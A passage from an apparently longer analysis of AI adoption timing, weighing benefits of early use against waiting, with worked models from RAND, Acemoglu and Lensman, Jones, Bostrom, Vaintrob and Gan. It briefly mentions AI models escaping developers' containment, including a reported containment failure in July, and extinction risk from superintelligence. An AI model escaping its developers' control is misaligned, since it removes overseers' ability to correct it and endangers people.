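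The Swedish researchers avoided this problem by randomly choosing which women's scans the AI would help to read. Economists can seldom do the same with whole firms. The customer support study came close because the company gave its assistant to employees at different times, which let the researchers compare those who had it with those still waiting. For the European estimate, the economists predicted each firm's use of AI from that of similar American firms. This removes some of the influence of good management, but it depends on the two groups being truly alike.

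### Evidence of real underadoption

An American hospital that rejected the sepsis model would have lowered the adoption figures, but the Michigan evidence suggests it would have been right to reject it. To show that people underuse a tool, a researcher needs evidence that it works better than the alternative in places like theirs, that many of those places don't use it, and that the reason is something other than well-founded doubt.

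AI-supported mammography comes closest to meeting these conditions, at least in programmes that resemble Sweden's. A hospital with the same machines and equally experienced radiologists is probably underusing AI if unclear procurement rules prevent it from buying the software. A hospital with different machines can reasonably doubt the software, but it could resolve much of that doubt by testing the software on its own past scans. The doubt justifies delay less with each year that the hospital doesn't run the test.

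Most of the other evidence meets only one or two of the conditions. Stalled government pilots show low use and often obstacles unrelated to the tool's quality, but few have shown a benefit. Surveys that find little AI use among small firms rarely establish that those firms would benefit from it.

The reason for low use is the hardest to establish, because managers may blame the budget for a decision they made out of distrust, or the reverse. A health ministry could test this more reliably with an experiment than with a questionnaire, by paying for the software at randomly chosen hospitals and leaving the others to fund it themselves. If the funded hospitals adopted it and found more cancers, lack of money had been delaying patients' diagnoses. If they still declined, the ministry would need to ask their radiologists what it did not know about the tool.

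## How to weigh adopting now against waiting

A hospital usually has to decide whether to adopt an AI tool before anyone knows exactly how well it will work there. It can start using the tool now or wait for more testing. Waiting is better when the harm it prevents later is greater than the net benefit patients lose in the meantime.

### The rule and an invented example

Suppose a tool saves B lives a year and, if hospitals adopt it now, causes H deaths a year. After w years of testing it would cause only h deaths a year. Over a period of N years, waiting saves more lives if

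(H − h) × (N − w) > (B − H) × w

The left side is the number of deaths that testing prevents once hospitals use the tool. The right side is the net number of lives the tool would have saved during the tests.

The numbers in this example are invented. A tool saves 100 lives a year and causes 20 deaths, and a year of testing would cut the deaths to 10. The table shows the net number of lives saved over 11 years, first in this simple case and then with two changes:

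| Invented case | Adopt now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Testing cuts deaths from 20 to 10 a year | 11 × 80 = 880 | 10 × 90 = 900 |
| Early use also cuts deaths, to 15 a year from the second year | 80 + (10 × 85) = 930 | 900 |
| Early use cuts deaths, but there is a 1% chance of an irreversible loss of 10,000 lives, which testing would remove | 930 − 100 = 830 | 900 |

In the simple case, testing prevents 100 deaths and the delay causes 80, so waiting saves more lives. This holds only if hospitals keep the tool for more than nine years. If a better product replaced it after five years, adopting now would save 400 lives and waiting would save 360. Frequent updates to AI products therefore weaken the case for a long test of any one version.

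The argument for waiting also depends on someone testing the tool during the year. If nobody does, waiting saves only 800 lives in the simple case.

A small change in the chance of disaster can reverse the result. With a 0.2% chance of losing 10,000 lives, adopting now would still be better, saving a net 910 lives on average against 900 for waiting. With a 0.4% chance it would be worse, saving 890. No ordinary trial could distinguish between those two probabilities, so the decision may depend on the figure with the least evidence behind it.

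### Self-driving cars

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the American research organisation RAND, published a calculation of this kind in 2017. They asked how safe self-driving cars should be before consumers can buy them. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their 500 scenarios for the United States:

| | Introduce early | Wait for nearly perfect cars |
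|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when they go on sale | 10% safer than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they cover 80% of miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this comparison, waiting results in 520,000 more deaths, even though people adopt the better cars faster. Early introduction saved more lives in all 500 scenarios over the long term and in nearly all conditions over the first 15 years, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

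The main reason is that the cars improve by driving. More cars on the road cover more miles in more kinds of weather and traffic, so their software improves sooner. In the early scenario they are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, five years before the nearly perfect cars would go on sale. Early use of the tool in the invented example has the same effect, but it is much weaker.

The results depend on the assumption that wider use makes the software improve faster. If developers could improve it just as quickly in simulations or with small test fleets, waiting would cause far fewer deaths, though the researchers thought this implausible. Crash records can show whether self-driving cars are safer per mile than human drivers on the same roads, but it is hard to tell from them how much of any improvement came from wider use, which matters more for this argument.

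The scenario's first step also failed to happen on time, since consumers could not buy such a car in 2020. Kalra pointed out that there was no accepted method for telling when a car was 10% safer than a person, so a regulator could not simply have adopted that threshold. A public backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and Kalra thought the right moment probably lay somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was then president of a self-driving vehicle company, and said that neither the spouse nor the company had influenced the report.

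The study is most useful for tools that improve with use and do limited damage when they fail. One faulty car, for example, may kill several people, but a regulator can then order the rest off the road.

### When the damage cannot be undone

Economists usually worry that people adopt new technology too slowly. Gans (2024) notes that people who call for a pause on AI have the opposite worry, that it will be adopted too quickly. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, set out conditions under which slow adoption is best.

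In one model, every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, such as disinformation that damages democracy. If the disaster comes, some industries cannot switch back, and the damage is proportional to the technology's capability at that point. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

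An industry should switch once the yearly gain from the new technology exceeds the expected yearly loss from a disaster. That loss is the chance of a disaster that year, times the chance that the industry could not switch back, times the total damage from being stuck with the technology. Industries where a disaster would do the least damage should therefore switch first.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% chance that a disaster will ever come and an average wait of 20 years if it does. They assume that half the industries using the technology cannot switch back and that the damage is between one and five times an industry's output. Under their formula, 20 years without a disaster would lower the chance that one ever comes from 20% to about 8%. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, the best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption.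 If it grows 1.8 points faster, the best path takes almost 60 years.

A better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. First, its capacity for damage grows along with its capacity for good. Second, when a technology could bring enormous benefits far into the future, a few years' delay removes only a small part of them, whereas a disaster could remove most of them. Both reasons apply only if the potential damage is large. If it is small, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth justifies faster adoption.

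The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrative, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the inputs are. They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed however many industries use the technology. RAND's researchers assumed nearly the reverse, that wide use produces much of the learning. Much of the disagreement about waiting is over how much society learns from using the technology. A hospital may learn about a scan-reading tool's errors only by running it on its own patients' scans, but nobody should have to release a pathogen to learn whether a chatbot's instructions work.

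In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a firm knows at least as much as the regulator about a technology's dangers but may not bear all the harm it causes. They prove that the regulator can guarantee the best worst-case result by capping how far the technology can expand in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. For example, a health ministry might let 10 hospitals use a tool, then raise the limit to 50 if their records reveal no new harm, or keep it at 10 if they do.

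Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that nobody can scale the technology back. That assumption fits a model whose weights are public better than software a hospital rents by the year. Reversibility is also partly a choice. *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, in Project Syndicate, argues for small experiments rather than a pause, so that harms are revealed while people can still limit them. Gans also recommends making AI adoption easier to reverse. A hospital could do this by keeping enough radiologists who can read scans without the tool, although that would use up some of the savings.

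In this kind of model, unregulated firms tend to adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman consider taxes on use, which work best if governments can set them industry by industry. If governments can't do that, they could keep the new technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen and let the others choose freely. The EU AI Act's risk tiers follow a similar logic, so strict rules for AI in power grids need not delay the adoption of a scheduling assistant.

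### Faster growth against the risk of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, applies the same kind of reasoning to the most extreme case. Suppose that advanced AI makes people's consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society should keep using it until

v = g / δ

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States v is about 6, because Americans consume around $40,000 a year each and official estimates imply that a year of life is worth around $250,000. Dividing 10% by 1% gives 10, so society should continue until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption.

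How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people who already have a lot. Economists measure this with a number called the coefficient of relative risk aversion:

| | Coefficient of 1 | Coefficient of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of using the AI | 40 | 4.5 |
| Final consumption, compared with today | 55 times | 1.57 times |
| Total chance of extinction accepted | 33% | 4% |

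If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio falls to 5. That is below 6, so society should not use the AI at all, whichever coefficient is right. Jones calls the 1% and 2% figures "completely made up". Since experts disagree about the risk by far more than one percentage point, a government cannot use the model to decide whether to proceed.

Jones's model does show which disagreements matter. In a second version, where the risk of extinction arises only once, when people first use the AI, Jones calculates that the highest risk worth taking is 4.9% with a coefficient of 2. Even if the AI made everyone infinitely rich at once, the limit would rise only to 7.1%, because people gain less and less from extra wealth. But if the AI brought 10% growth and also halved the death rate, the limit would rise to 29%, because longer lives directly offset the risk of death.

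Jones's calculation treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. People who also value humanity's survival for its own sake would accept less risk of extinction than the calculation allows.

Jones also leaves out the possibility of delaying the AI while researchers make it safer. Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), considers paying for such work. American policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's output per head. In most of the scenarios Jones considered, this justified spending at least 1% of national output each year on reducing the risk, even with no weight on future generations. How much a government should spend still depends on how much the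 spending reduces the risk.

### When to launch a superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares launching superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work) to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

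Bostrom first considers a choice between launching now and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cut everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect around 1,400 years. Launching therefore increases their life expectancy if the chance x that it kills everyone satisfies

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means any x below about 97%. This startling figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

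Even when the limit is high, waiting can be better than launching at once, because it may make success more likely. Bostrom finds that the best delay is 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50% and safety research cuts it by 10% a year. If research cuts it by 50% a year, the best delay falls to 3.9 years, since most of the improvement comes sooner. If research achieves nothing, waiting only lets more people die of other causes. These results count every future year of life equally, and discounting later years can lengthen the best delay considerably.

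Safety research may also go faster once developers have the finished system to study. For many of the values Bostrom tried, the best strategy was therefore to build the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would have to keep the system contained during the pause, and OpenAI's failure to contain its models in July is a reason to doubt that they could.

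Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now. If future generations also count, extinction is a much greater loss and delay a smaller one, since most of those people would be born after any pause. Bostrom notes that earlier work found even very long delays could be best from that point of view. He also says the paper's models do not on their own imply any particular policy.

### Precaution and its own risks

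The precautionary principle, which the EU's code of practice invokes, holds that governments should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against a serious danger. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precautions create risks too. If a government must avoid every action that might do serious harm, it can neither approve a new medicine, which may have side effects, nor block it, since patients may die without it.

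Pausing AI could also backfire, according to Bostrom. Work might move to less careful developers or into secret military programmes, or better chips might accumulate and allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. A pause that came too early might also make people less willing to accept a later one when it was needed.

Sunstein's objection is strong against a rule that considers only one side of the decision, but weaker against precaution aimed at irreversible harm. The government in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is indifferent to risk and compares average gains with average losses, yet it still waits because waiting preserves an option that a disaster would remove. But delay can also do irreversible harm. A cancer patient who dies before the hospital finishes its tests cannot benefit from the results. So a government has to estimate the size and probability of the irreversible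 losses from both waiting and adopting.

### Steady adoption or a later rush

Vaintrob (2025) argues in *The AI Adoption Gap*, published by the research organisation Forethought, that the US government should adopt AI steadily now because a crisis may otherwise force it to do so in a hurry. Agencies would then have less time to test systems, train staff and secure their data. The systems might also be more capable and more dangerous by that point, and a few suppliers might have more bargaining power over the government.

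In the invented example, suppose that hospitals wait a year without testing the tool, then adopt it so hastily that it causes 30 deaths a year. Waiting would save 700 lives, while adopting at once would save 880. Vaintrob's argument therefore adds a disadvantage of waiting that the simple rule leaves out.

As evidence that the government is behind, Vaintrob reports that private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to relate to AI. The Department of Defense accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts, so civilian agencies were further behind than the total suggests. But the number of uses that civilian agencies disclosed more than doubled between 2023 and 2024. None of these figures is enough to show underadoption.

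Vaintrob gives two further reasons for adopting AI. Officials may need it to keep up with fast-moving dangers, including those from AI itself, and elected governments could lose influence to companies that use it better. But Vaintrob also warns that hasty adoption could let outsiders manipulate government systems, put unreliable software in charge of important work, or provoke other countries into a race. Even steady adoption might make officials too comfortable with automation.

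Vaintrob rejects a general campaign for faster adoption, partly because loud advocacy could lead agencies to buy weak products. Vaintrob instead favours measures that make adoption both faster and safer, such as hiring technical staff, repairing old data systems and separating low-risk from high-risk uses in procurement rules, and also proposes teams of outside experts who could join the government in an emergency.

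The prediction of a rush is plausible but untested, and Vaintrob does not compare agencies that adopted early with agencies that adopted in a crisis. Hiring staff and repairing data systems would be worthwhile even if the prediction is wrong, but installing AI agents in an office that doesn't yet need them would be harder to justify in that case.

### Using existing tools and building more powerful ones

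People often use the case for adopting an existing tool to argue for building more powerful models, but the two decisions carry different risks. The Swedish mammography trial, for example, supports using that software in similar hospitals, but it is not evidence about whether a company should train a model that might escape its control. The argument about missed benefits is especially easy to stretch this way, among the four arguments for adoption, because a speaker can move from a tool that finds tumours today to a future model that might cure cancer.

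Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes two kinds of danger. "State hazard" is the danger of operating a model of a given capability, and it accumulates for as long as people use the model. "Step hazard" is the danger of moving to a more capable model whose properties nobody yet knows. A pause in development stops the step hazard while it lasts, but the state hazard continues.

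Adopting AI and developing more capable models also use the same computers. An AI company divides its computing power among serving customers, research to make models more capable, and safety research. It could stop the capability research, move that computing power to safety and still serve customers as before. It could even give all its computing power to customers. Hospitals and offices could then adopt AI faster during a pause in frontier development than without one, although they would wait longer for better models.

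Stricter plans do reduce the value customers get. Gan calculates the loss for a scenario based on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In this scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if development continues at full speed. Under one plan, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then resumes development while still giving safety all the computing power that development doesn't need. This cuts the chance of catastrophe to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. Customers get nothing for the first two years, but lose only 13% of the value of five years' service, because the later services are worth so much more.

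If safety research is as productive as in the scenario's central estimate, customers lose less, 4.1%, under a plan that begins with 7.5 months of safety work. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so these percentages are only as reliable as the judgements behind them. Timing would also matter a great deal to a hospital that lost its AI service for two years, whatever the five-year total.

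Using AI can also speed up its development. Vaintrob warns that more government use would probably attract investment into AI development and leave less time to prepare for the most dangerous systems. The size of this effect depends on what the government buys. Thousands of subscriptions to a leading chatbot directly help finance the next frontier model, while a contract for a narrow tool that reads scans does little to pay for it.
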